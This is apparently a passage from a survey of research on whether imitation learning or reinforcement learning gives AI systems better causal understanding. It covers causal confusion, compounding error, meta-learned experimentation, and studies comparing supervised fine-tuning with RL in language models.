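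Yu mainly studies world-action models, a recent type of robot controller that predicts a future, such as the next few seconds of video, and then infers the action that goes with it. Yu proved that if a world-action model and a cloned policy learn perfectly from the same demonstrations, they choose actions with the same probabilities, even though only the world-action model predicts what will happen. At the junction where 90% of demonstrators turned left, a world-action model predicts a view of the left-hand street 90% of the time, and so turns left 90% of the time.

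The same model could also support planning. By Bayes' rule, its predictions imply what usually followed each action, and a planner could compare those results. This works only for actions the demonstrator sometimes took, and only if no hidden factor affected both the action and the result. Yu's equivalence also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so world-action models may still learn faster in practice, for example from large collections of video. Reward plays little part in the separation, because the learner in Yu's proof is given the value of each outcome in advance and lacks only a trial of the second option.

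### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Hidden information causes another problem when an imitator starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there:

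P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is opened half of the time and that a prize always follows. Both predictions are accurate for the expert. Suppose the model then takes the expert's place, but has no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts a prize with probability 1, as it would have for box 2. It should instead treat the choice as an intervention. A random choice carries no information about where the prize is, so P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) is still ½.

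In a longer task, the mistake compounds. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert playing a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know which arm is best pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. But an imitator that counts its own pull as the expert's raises the probability to 1/3 even though it lost, because the expert would probably have pulled the best arm.

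In one run of twenty rounds, this imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times. In another it also mostly pulled a wrong arm, and in a third it happened to settle on the best one. When the imitator treated its own pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

A chatbot's own earlier words are choices of this kind. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. They expect the effect to be negligible when the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and large when it is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

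Their remedy keeps the expert involved during training. The agent makes its own choice, and then the expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the right choice. Training raises the agent's probability of making the expert's choice, but the agent's own choice stays in its history, so the agent learns that its past choices are not evidence about the hidden fact. Recordings alone can't provide this training in general. Once the agent opens a different box from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the agent's choice may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. More recordings don't help, because they all come from an expert who knew where the prize was.

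Ordinary RL avoids the delusion. An agent that opens boxes at random wins half the time, and its estimate of the reward settles at ½. But the problem returns in methods such as Decision Transformer, which predict each action from a target for the total remaining reward. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action. If high totals occurred mainly in easy environments in the training data, a system given a high target may act as if its environment were easy.

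### Demonstrators who see more than the imitator

An imitator may also rely on the wrong observations. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated robots navigating mazes in the wind. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During the demonstrations, an eastward gust moves the compass needle and coincides with the expert's right turns, so the imitator learns to turn right when the compass points east. When the wind changes, the imitator steers into walls.

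Imitators that used every observation almost never reached the goal. The two best methods ignored the compass and averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. Tagor and colleagues chose the inputs using a causal diagram of the task, so the methods did not learn for themselves that the compass was misleading. One of the two, Causal SQIL, also combines imitation with RL. It practises in the maze and runs RL on an artificial reward of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step of its own.

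Under stronger assumptions, a fixed set of demonstrations can be enough. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of learning to price airline tickets. The experts know about seasonal demand, but the records omit it, so the imitator can at best infer it from past prices and sales. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the profit margin. An imitator that clones the recorded prices treats these cost changes as part of the experts' policy.

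Shao and colleagues remove this bias using older history. If a change in costs affects prices for at most *k* weeks, events more than *k* weeks ago are unrelated to this week's costs. Any relation between those events and this week's price must come from the experts' policy. The method needs a good estimate of *k*, and it assumes that the noise is added to the action the expert intended. It also becomes less precise as *k* grows, because older events predict the present less well.

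### Compounding error

Even with the right observations, behaviour cloning is not reliable over long tasks. With the compass removed, cloning in Tagor and colleagues' experiments reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps, and 71% in one that takes about 700. With a humanoid robot in a maze of more than 1,000 steps, it reached 31%. Small errors took the robots to places the demonstrations didn't cover, where they made more errors, a problem called compounding error.

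The classical analysis is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a clone makes an error with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the clone's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. The bound grows with the square of *T* because one early error can spoil every later step. A clone that has a 0.1% error rate and never recovers from its first error gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately, it would average 0.1 and 0.2.

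Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce this growth. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations and then runs that policy. The expert labels each state the policy reached with the right action, and the algorithm adds these labels to the data and trains again on everything. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in states that the learner's own policies reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A car that drifts towards the kerb can steer back, so *u* is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T*. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

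DAgger lets an imitator learn from its own mistakes without a reward, as long as an expert is available to answer questions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning is often less fragile than the classical bound suggests. They studied cloning that maximises log-probability, as LLM training does. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability 1 − δ the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

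8*R* ln(2*N*/δ) / *n*,

where *R* is the largest possible total reward, *N* is the number of policies the learner could end up with and *n* is the number of demonstrations. With *R* = 1, a million possible policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.14 with 95% probability, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward, *R* grows with the length of the task, and so does the shortfall, but only in proportion.

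The proof compares complete runs of the clone and the expert. The two behave identically until their first disagreement, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is acting. A disagreement can lower the total reward by at most *R*, and it becomes less likely as the number of complete demonstrations grows.

The result assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner could represent. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as nearly all neural-network policies do, to keep the number of demonstrations needed from growing further with the task's length. Under these conditions, no method of querying the expert can improve on the guarantee for every class of policies. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length, and querying the expert doesn't remove that growth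 in general.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, regret did not rise significantly with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did rise when a model had to close sequences of brackets, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a case in which exploration helps a great deal. The expert follows one of two policies, and a state it never visits reveals which one. A learner that deliberately visits this state can identify the expert's policy after a few attempts. Cloning gets no data from this state, and DAgger doesn't deliberately visit it. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that an imitator can gain from experiments without receiving a reward.

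Their guarantee doesn't extend to many robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some of these tasks a clone's error when it acts exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems, and the learner can't tell from the data which one it is in. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a learner that copies the demonstrations closely must destabilise one of them.

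A learner that knew how its actions change the state could in principle avoid the trap, so a world model would directly help an imitator here. The result also applies to offline RL, since it concerns any method that learns only from the expert's data. It covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies that commit to several actions at a time can do better, and that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies, neither of which requires a reward.

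### Learning to plan from examples and from reward

Theory may also explain why RL improves language models. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) reduced planning to finding a route through points joined by one-way connections. They trained a small language model on routes between about a fifth of the connected pairs of points and tested it on the rest.

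Perfect supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provably reproduces how often each next point followed a given current point and destination in the examples. Suppose the examples include routes from A through B to C, and routes from B to D, but no route to D that passes through A. The route A–B–D is valid, but no example goes from A to D, so SFT doesn't train the model to favour B when it is at A and heading for D. A model can therefore succeed on known routes without learning to combine their connections into new routes.

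Wang and colleagues then analysed policy gradient, the basic form of RL behind most LLM training. If a valid route earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the training loss is the same as for SFT on the valid routes the model has just generated. The reward filters out invalid routes, and the improvement comes from new routes the model finds while exploring. In the experiments, further SFT on the original examples reduced accuracy on unseen pairs, while RL increased it.

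RL also reduced the variety of routes the model generated. When every route it generates is valid, they all receive the same reward, but random sampling still strengthens whichever route happens to come up. By the end of training, the model produced only one route for each pair, and its accuracy on unseen pairs had begun to fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved more routes but limited accuracy.

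Q-learning estimates how much reward each next step will lead to, and its results depended heavily on how the reward was defined. When the only reward was for completing a valid route, the estimates for a given destination became the same for nearly every next step, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 1 for each step along a connection that doesn't exist. With these rewards, the estimates approached 1 for a next point that was both connected to the current one and able to lead to the destination, 0 if only one of these was true, and −1 if neither was.

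The model had now learned the structure of the map. It did about as well when the practice routes came from the earlier SFT model, so it didn't need to generate its own data. But the penalty came from checking every step against the true map, so the designers had put the missing knowledge into the reward. The test also varied only the goals and kept the connections the same.

### The limits of reward

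RL loses much of its causal advantage when it learns from logs. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records don't include severity. A doctor who can see the difference gives a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. The drug improves recovery rates in both groups, yet in the records, 54% of the patients who took it recovered, compared with 75% of those who didn't.

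| Who chooses the treatment | What they do | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Usually treats severe cases | 64.5% |
| An imitator that can't see severity | Treats half at random | 62.5% |
| RL trained on the records | Treats nobody | 55% |
| RL that tries both options on new patients | Treats everybody | 70% |

Here, adding rewards to the records makes the result worse than imitation. Schulte and Poupart therefore think explicit causal modelling can help most in offline RL. An RL system with a causal model that includes severity would at least have a basis for not treating correlations in the records as causal effects.

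An agent that learns from its own actions may also stop experimenting too early. Suppose one option always gives a reward of ½, and another gives 1 in 80% of cases and nothing in the rest. An agent that tries each once and then keeps to whichever gave more will abandon the better option 20% of the time. Its later experience will contain no more information about that option than a recording of someone who never chose it, and if the option changes, the agent won't find out. Wang and colleagues' proof that Q-learning recovers the map assumes that the agent keeps trying every step, including the bad ones, which an agent that has settled on one good route no longer does.

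A single reward also depends on only some of an action's effects. If a robot is rewarded for each cup it fetches, the reward cannot distinguish between two kitchens where every way of acting fetches the same number of cups. An open cupboard door may let the heat out in one of them, but the robot would not learn this from the reward. This fits the earlier finding that the best policy for one reward need not contain more information than a list of actions.

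Finally, an agent can experiment only with what it can act on. A robot that can't touch a barometer can't learn by trial whether moving the needle would change the air pressure.

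## Experiments where the causal structure is known

A robot that works well in a new kitchen may have learned what causes what, or it may rely on clues that happen to be the same there. Researchers can tell the difference in small worlds they have built, because they know every cause and can add a misleading clue or leave a causal link out of training. In 2019, one such experiment showed that imitators can mistake clues for causes, and another showed that an agent can learn through RL to run experiments of its own. A 2023 experiment showed that an agent can also learn this through imitation.

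### The brake light

Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and a network learns to drive by behaviour cloning from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard. The network can match the driver's braking almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake. If the dashboard is hidden in the recordings, the network has to learn from the road and drives better.

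De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) used this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* to introduce causal confusion, in which a clone fails because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. The clone gets worse when it receives more information, even though the information is accurate.

The problem extends beyond dashboards, because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. If a driver makes 1,000 decisions on a journey and switches between braking and not braking 20 times, the rule "do the same as last time" gets 98% of the decisions right. A network that follows this rule will do very well on recordings of other journeys, where the same pattern holds. But when the network is driving, it starts off not braking and so never brakes.

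De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in five tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a steep hill, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards. The other three tasks were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, and in these a small number on the screen showed the previous action. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but replaced the previous action with random noise or, in the Atari games, left the screen unaltered.

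All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. The scores of networks that did not see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Networks that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

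De Haan and colleagues also reproduced results from a driving study by Dequan Wang and others, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some of the networks in that study saw the car's recent positions and some did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

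The network with history predicted the expert better but drove worse, a pattern also seen in Pong. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because it would have made the predictions worse too. But this is weaker evidence than the five tasks provide, because nobody controlled what the history revealed. The collision counts also varied a great deal, with spreads of 5.72 and 2.55.

### Finding the causes by trial

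De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each possible set of inputs as a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to. MountainCar has three inputs (position, speed and the added previous action), so there are 2³ = 8 hypotheses. They train a single network to imitate the expert under all eight by blanking out a random selection of inputs during training and giving the network a record of which ones are missing.

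The network then plays whole episodes using different sets of inputs, and the program records the total reward for each episode. A linear regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the total. For example, if episodes with the previous action score 30 points lower on average than otherwise identical episodes without it, that input gets a weight of −30. The program then chooses sets containing that input less and less often, and finally keeps the inputs with positive weights.

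The regression makes larger problems manageable because it needs only one weight per input. In Pong, a separate network compressed each image into 30 numbers, which have about a billion possible subsets but need only 30 weights. The method works best if each number describes a separate feature of the scene. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three MountainCar inputs so that each one mixed position, speed and previous action, the score after 30 episodes fell from −137 to −145.

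In MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the right inputs and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched imitators that used the same compressed images without the previous action, and in Enduro it recovered part of the loss. To check the result in Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the numbers the method had rejected with random values and turned the altered set back into an image. The ball and paddles stayed in place, but the digit showing the previous action changed.

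The network learned its actions here by imitation, and reward only showed which inputs to trust. A second version used an expert instead of reward. The candidate policies acted in the environment, and the expert then said what to do in the states where the policies disagreed most. This also identified the right inputs in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer expert queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. It did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score.

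Later methods try to prevent the confusion during training. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes several. One removes all trace of a known misleading clue from the network's internal representation. Another trains a second model on the clue alone and uses its errors to decide which demonstrations should count for more. A third hides whole objects at random, so that the imitator can't depend on any single one. Researchers can also train several imitators that rely on different features, then use validation data to choose between them.

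Instead of using experiments to find the causes, the more recent methods of Shao and colleagues (2025) and Tagor and colleagues (2026) assume more about the task. Most of these methods therefore need information that the demonstrations don't contain. If the assumptions are wrong, the imitator may discard a real cause or keep a false one.

### Confusion in agents trained by reward

An RL agent can discover by acting that the brake light doesn't cause braking, but only if it tries the right actions. In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that RL agents can become causally confused even while they interact with their environment. Many RL algorithms became confused when they explored too little, including some with mathematical guarantees of efficient learning. The confused agents could fail badly after a mild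 change in their surroundings. Lyle and colleagues' method, which explores by testing causal hypotheses, avoided the confusion better than existing methods.

Success can reduce exploration. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, point out that once an RL agent settles into a routine, the routine creates spurious correlations between observations and rewards. A delivery robot that always takes the same corridor because that route has worked might learn to turn left after a red door, although the kitchen is on the left only when the robot comes from that direction.

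Gupta and colleagues studied offline RL, in which the agent can't explore. In their simplest task, a vehicle on a grid has to pass a traffic light, often behind other vehicles. A yellow tile in the corner lights up whenever the vehicle in front is stationary. Stopping when the tile was lit was the right decision in 98% of the recorded data. To see what the agent had learned, they tested it in scenes where the tile didn't match the right decision. In one, the light was red, but the road ahead was clear and the tile was off. In another, the light was green and the road was clear, but the tile was on.

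Agents that could see the tile needed four times as many training steps to learn the right behaviour as agents that couldn't. They eventually learned it because the recordings contained a few cases where the tile was misleading. Gupta and colleagues sped this up by training several estimates of future reward together and practising more on the examples where the estimates disagreed. With this change, agents that saw the tile learned about as fast as those trained without it.

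They found a similar effect in a maze game. The training data contained 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place. Some agents could find their way to the top right corner of difficult mazes, but went there even when the goal was somewhere else. Agents that practised on the more informative examples needed half as much training to match the best score of agents that sampled the data evenly.

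Gupta and colleagues also repeated de Haan and colleagues' test, in which the screen shows the agent's previous action, with offline RL agents in 20 Atari games. The previous action confused the agents in only a few games. In Enduro, it made them learn more slowly and score less, and choosing informative examples raised the best score by about 40%. With 70% of the data, this method still beat uniform sampling of all the data. Reward may protect agents in many of the other games, but Gupta and colleagues didn't train imitators on these games, so their result doesn't establish this.

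Causal confusion also affects reinforcement learning, and researchers are still working on the problem. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, takes a causal approach to making deep RL robust to confounding.

### Learning to experiment from reward

An RL agent may also learn how to find causes, which would let it identify them in worlds it has never encountered. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) were the first to demonstrate this directly with model-free RL, in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related problems so that it learns how to solve new ones. The network's weights were fixed during the tests, so it could only store what it learned about a new problem in its memory.

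Each problem was a causal graph with five variables, one of which the agent couldn't see. Every variable equalled the sum of its causes, each multiplied by 1 or −1, plus a little random noise. Dasgupta and colleagues kept back 408 of the 59,049 possible graphs for testing and made sure none was a relabelled version of a training graph.

Each episode lasted five steps. In the first four, the agent could investigate, for example by setting a variable to 5 and looking at the others. In the fifth, the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent chose a variable and received its value as the reward. Choosing at random among all the variables earned −1.25 on average, while choosing at random among those the environment had not set earned about 0.

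To do better than that, the agent has to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Take a graph in which A raises B, B lowers both C and D, and C lowers D, always by the same amount as the cause changes. These are the average values of the other variables when C is at −5:

| Variable | If C happens to be −5 | If the environment sets C to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 0 |
| B | 3.3 | 0 |
| D | 1.7 | 5 |

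When C happens to be low, the most likely reason is that B is high. An agent that uses only the correlations therefore chooses B and earns about 0. Setting C from outside doesn't affect B, so an agent that uses the causal structure chooses D and earns about 5.

Dasgupta and colleagues varied the information the agents could collect. *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies* (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the work, illustrates the conditions with the question of whether smoking causes cancer. An observational agent sees people picked at random. A conditional agent can ask to see people who smoke a lot, but can't change what anybody does. An interventional agent gets the results of a trial that assigns people to smoke or not. The researchers trained eight copies of each agent and tested them on 1,632 episodes.

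The conditional agents earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). They did so only when the variable that the environment set had a cause of its own, the only case where causal and correlational answers differ. So these agents had learned to draw some causal conclusions from observations.

Interventions helped most when the variable that the environment set shared a hidden cause with another variable. In those cases, the interventional agents did clearly better than the conditional ones (p = 10⁻⁵), and their scores were close to the best possible. Over all the test graphs, they did only slightly better (p = 0.06). Agents that chose their own interventions also did better than agents that received random ones.

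A final group of agents answered counterfactual questions. Their last step reused the random noise from the step before, so they had to work out which variable would have been highest in that earlier step if the environment had set a different variable. If a variable had an expected value of 5 and came out at 5.2, the agent could infer that noise had added 0.2 and allow for this in its answer. These agents did better than the interventional agents (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), but only when several variables had the same expected value and the noise determined which was highest. Outside a simulator, chance events can't usually be replayed, so an agent would rarely be rewarded for answering a counterfactual question correctly.

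The agents may also have found a shortcut. Dasgupta and colleagues note that setting a variable to −5 has nearly the opposite effect to setting it to 5, apart from the noise. An agent could set each visible variable to 5 once, remember the results and reverse their signs in the final step. This requires knowing the results of interventions, but not working out the graph. In a further test, the effect of each cause depended on its value plus its square, so reversing the signs would no longer work. The interventional agents still did well. But another shortcut might help there, since a direct cause has an effect of the same sign at 5 (5 + 25 = 30) as at −5 (−5 + 25 = 20).

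Reward alone did not produce these abilities. A standard RL agent with no memory averaged 0.08, which is what an agent gets by avoiding the variable at −5 and guessing. The successful agents had memory, were trained on thousands of different graphs, and received rewards that depended on causes. All the agents were trained with RL, so the differences between the conditional and interventional agents must come from their data, and the experiment can't show whether imitation would have worked as well.

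### Learning to experiment by imitation

In 2022, Kosoy and others compared RL with behaviour cloning in an environment where agents had to discover causal rules. Cloning did poorly, and a Decision Transformer did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn how to experiment from records of other people's experiments. They argue that an imitator can learn a procedure for finding causes and use it in each new world, so it doesn't have to learn that world's causes from its training data. Recordings of experiments also contain the results of interventions, even though the imitator did not choose the interventions.

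The agents trained on causal graphs with five variables, A to E. In each episode, an expert set every variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the results. The expert was then given a variable to maximise and made the best intervention. The agents learned only by behaviour cloning and never saw the same episode twice.

In the training graphs, D never affected E, directly or through other variables. In the test graphs, E depended most strongly on a chain of causes that included D, and in the hardest tests, the best way to raise E was to set D. An agent couldn't simply transfer what it had learned about another pair of variables, because each variable had its own inputs and actions.

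The agents still earned close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared their choices with four simpler strategies. One repeated the intervention that had produced the highest value, and another picked the intervention with the largest effect and reversed its sign if necessary. The other two relied on correlations. The agents' choices matched the expert's more closely than any of these strategies did, so the shortcut available in the 2019 experiment doesn't fully explain their success.

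The agents needed to experiment at test time. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested other agents without the experimental phase, and these did much worse. Agents that could watch the variables change but not intervene did better than agents that got no information, but far worse than agents that could experiment.

Variety in the training data also mattered. The main experiment used 1,277 graph structures. With 428, the agents generalised less well, and with 195 they did poorly on the new graphs and got worse as training went on. The agents were more robust to a change in the type of causal effect. Those trained on graphs with linear effects earned over 75% of the best possible reward when the effects became nonlinear.

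Another test had ten variables, only five of which were relevant in each episode. The expert received a cue showing which five mattered and experimented only on those. The agents learned to do the same, including for combinations of relevant variables that had never appeared in training. They had learned to use the cue to choose their experiments, as well as to repeat a fixed sequence.

This success is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' account of delusion, in which an imitator treats its own choices as evidence about what the expert knew. The expert here chose its experiments without using any knowledge of the hidden causes, so an imitator that repeats them learns nothing false from its own choice of experiment. By the time it has to pursue the goal, it has seen the results. If the expert had known the graph and gone straight to the best intervention, the imitator would have had no experiments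 to copy.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a harder environment, where the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. In each of the first three trials, it could experiment by using a magic wand to change one feature of an object, then picking an object to see whether it earned a reward. In the final trial, it had no wand, and a different object was unique in each feature.

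The imitators learned to experiment and to use the results, including with new combinations of features. They also coped with harder starting arrangements than any they had seen in training. In these arrangements, changing one object made a different object unique. As well as copying actions, the imitators learned to predict short explanations, such as that shape was the important feature and that the object was uniquely square. Agents that didn't learn to predict explanations learned the task much less well.

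In one version, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so no number of demonstrations could show which feature mattered. At test time, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents usually chose the object that was unique in the feature their training explanations had mentioned, whether shape or texture. The explanations had in effect told the imitators which feature to use, so the imitators did not discover the cause for themselves.

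Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter LLM trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could generalise to the third, but only when the prompt included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It still did far better than chance when an extra object appeared in the final trial.

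The choice of demonstrations made a large difference. In the successful prompts, the expert always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. When the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, and texture was the feature left out of the examples, Chinchilla did much worse. None of those examples showed the expert testing texture or continuing after two failed experiments. Lampinen and colleagues also selected the best of ten prompts for each condition, using tasks with the two familiar features, so the results show what Chinchilla could do with a good prompt rather than how it would normally behave.

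### Interventions and the training objective

In the two studies of experimenting agents, access to interventions affected causal ability even though the training signal stayed the same. Among agents that learned from reward, those that could intervene did better when there were hidden common causes. The imitators performed poorly when they could not experiment at test time. De Haan and colleagues' imitators also improved once they could try out different policies, whether those policies were evaluated by reward or by an expert.

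None of these experiments compares an RL agent and an imitator trained on the same interventional data, so they can't show that the training objective makes no difference. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim this, and they expect agents that learn actively to develop more robust causal strategies in general, partly because such agents can correct their own mistakes.

Dasgupta and colleagues' RL agents also learned which experiments to run from the reward they earned later, whereas Lampinen and colleagues wrote the experimental routine that their imitators copied. If nobody has demonstrated a good way to investigate a problem, an RL agent may still find one, but an imitator has nothing to copy. Needing demonstrations limits an LLM less than a robot, because scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe many experiments, often with an explanation of what the results meant.

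## Language models fine-tuned by reward and by imitation

Language models allow a more direct comparison of reward and imitation than most systems do. Researchers can train one copy of a pre-trained model by RL and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then test both on problems that neither was trained on. Prominent comparisons in 2025 strongly favoured RL. Later comparisons used more and better data for SFT, and most of the gap closed.

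### New card values and new direction words

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that most later studies respond to. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-weight model from Meta that takes text and images, on two tasks whose rules appear in the prompt.

In the card game, the model sees four cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. For a hand of ace, 3, 6 and king, one solution is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 when the king counts as 10. When it counts as 13, that formula gives 33, but (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 equals 24.

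In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through New York, given either street photographs or a text description of them. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", and then had to choose between "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks.

Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT. From that starting point they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. These were the results under the new rules:

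| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game figures are the share of hands the model solved within five attempts, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps it got right.

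In every row, RL improved on the starting model and further SFT made it worse. But some of RL's gains were small, and the model still failed on 85% of the text hands after RL. In navigation with images, getting 45% of the steps right rarely completes a route, and neither method raised the share of completed routes above 1%.

RL also generalised better to new images under the old rules. When models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, RL raised success from 23.6% to 41.2%, while further SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Models trained on New York routes were tested on 18 new ones in nine cities around the world. The starting model completed 3 of them, the SFT model 2 and the RL model 14.

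Part of RL's gain in the card game came from practice at revising answers. During RL, the model received a message when its formula was wrong and could try again. With up to ten attempts per hand in training, RL added 5.99 percentage points to the model's score under the new rule, but with a single attempt it added only 0.48. Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and the messages about them. The model's score under the new rule still fell, which they attributed to the nature of SFT rather than its data.

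### A missing skill or an ignored instruction

The navigation score of 1.3% is suspiciously low, because picking at random from the six permitted actions (four turns, going forward and stopping) would have been right about 17% of the time. A model that had only lost the ability to navigate should have scored higher.

In an example from Chu and colleagues, a heavily fine-tuned model was given directions to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt listed "right" as an allowed action. The model answered "northwest", which would have been correct under the old rule. This suggests that it understood the directions but failed because it ignored the new list of actions.

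RL did not repair this damage when Chu and colleagues started it from a model that SFT had pushed below 1% accuracy on the new rule. RL in the card game also failed without SFT, because the original model gave long, unstructured answers, such as an unfinished program for trying every combination, and the checker could not find a formula to reward. So the RL result in the table depends on a moderate amount of imitation beforehand.

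In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had lost a skill or were ignoring instructions. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. During SFT, the moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4, and success fell from over 90% to zero.

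They then kept the new prompt but changed the scoring program so that it accepted only the old words. The two models they tested solved 93% and 90% of the puzzles, so the models could still play Sokoban but had learned to disregard a part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

If that diagnosis is right, varying the instructions should fix the problem. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the names of the moves with random words, different in each training example, and varied the card values in the other game. Separately, they replaced the bare answers in the training data with answers that included written reasoning. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

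| Training | Familiar Sokoban | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes | Card game with values of 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

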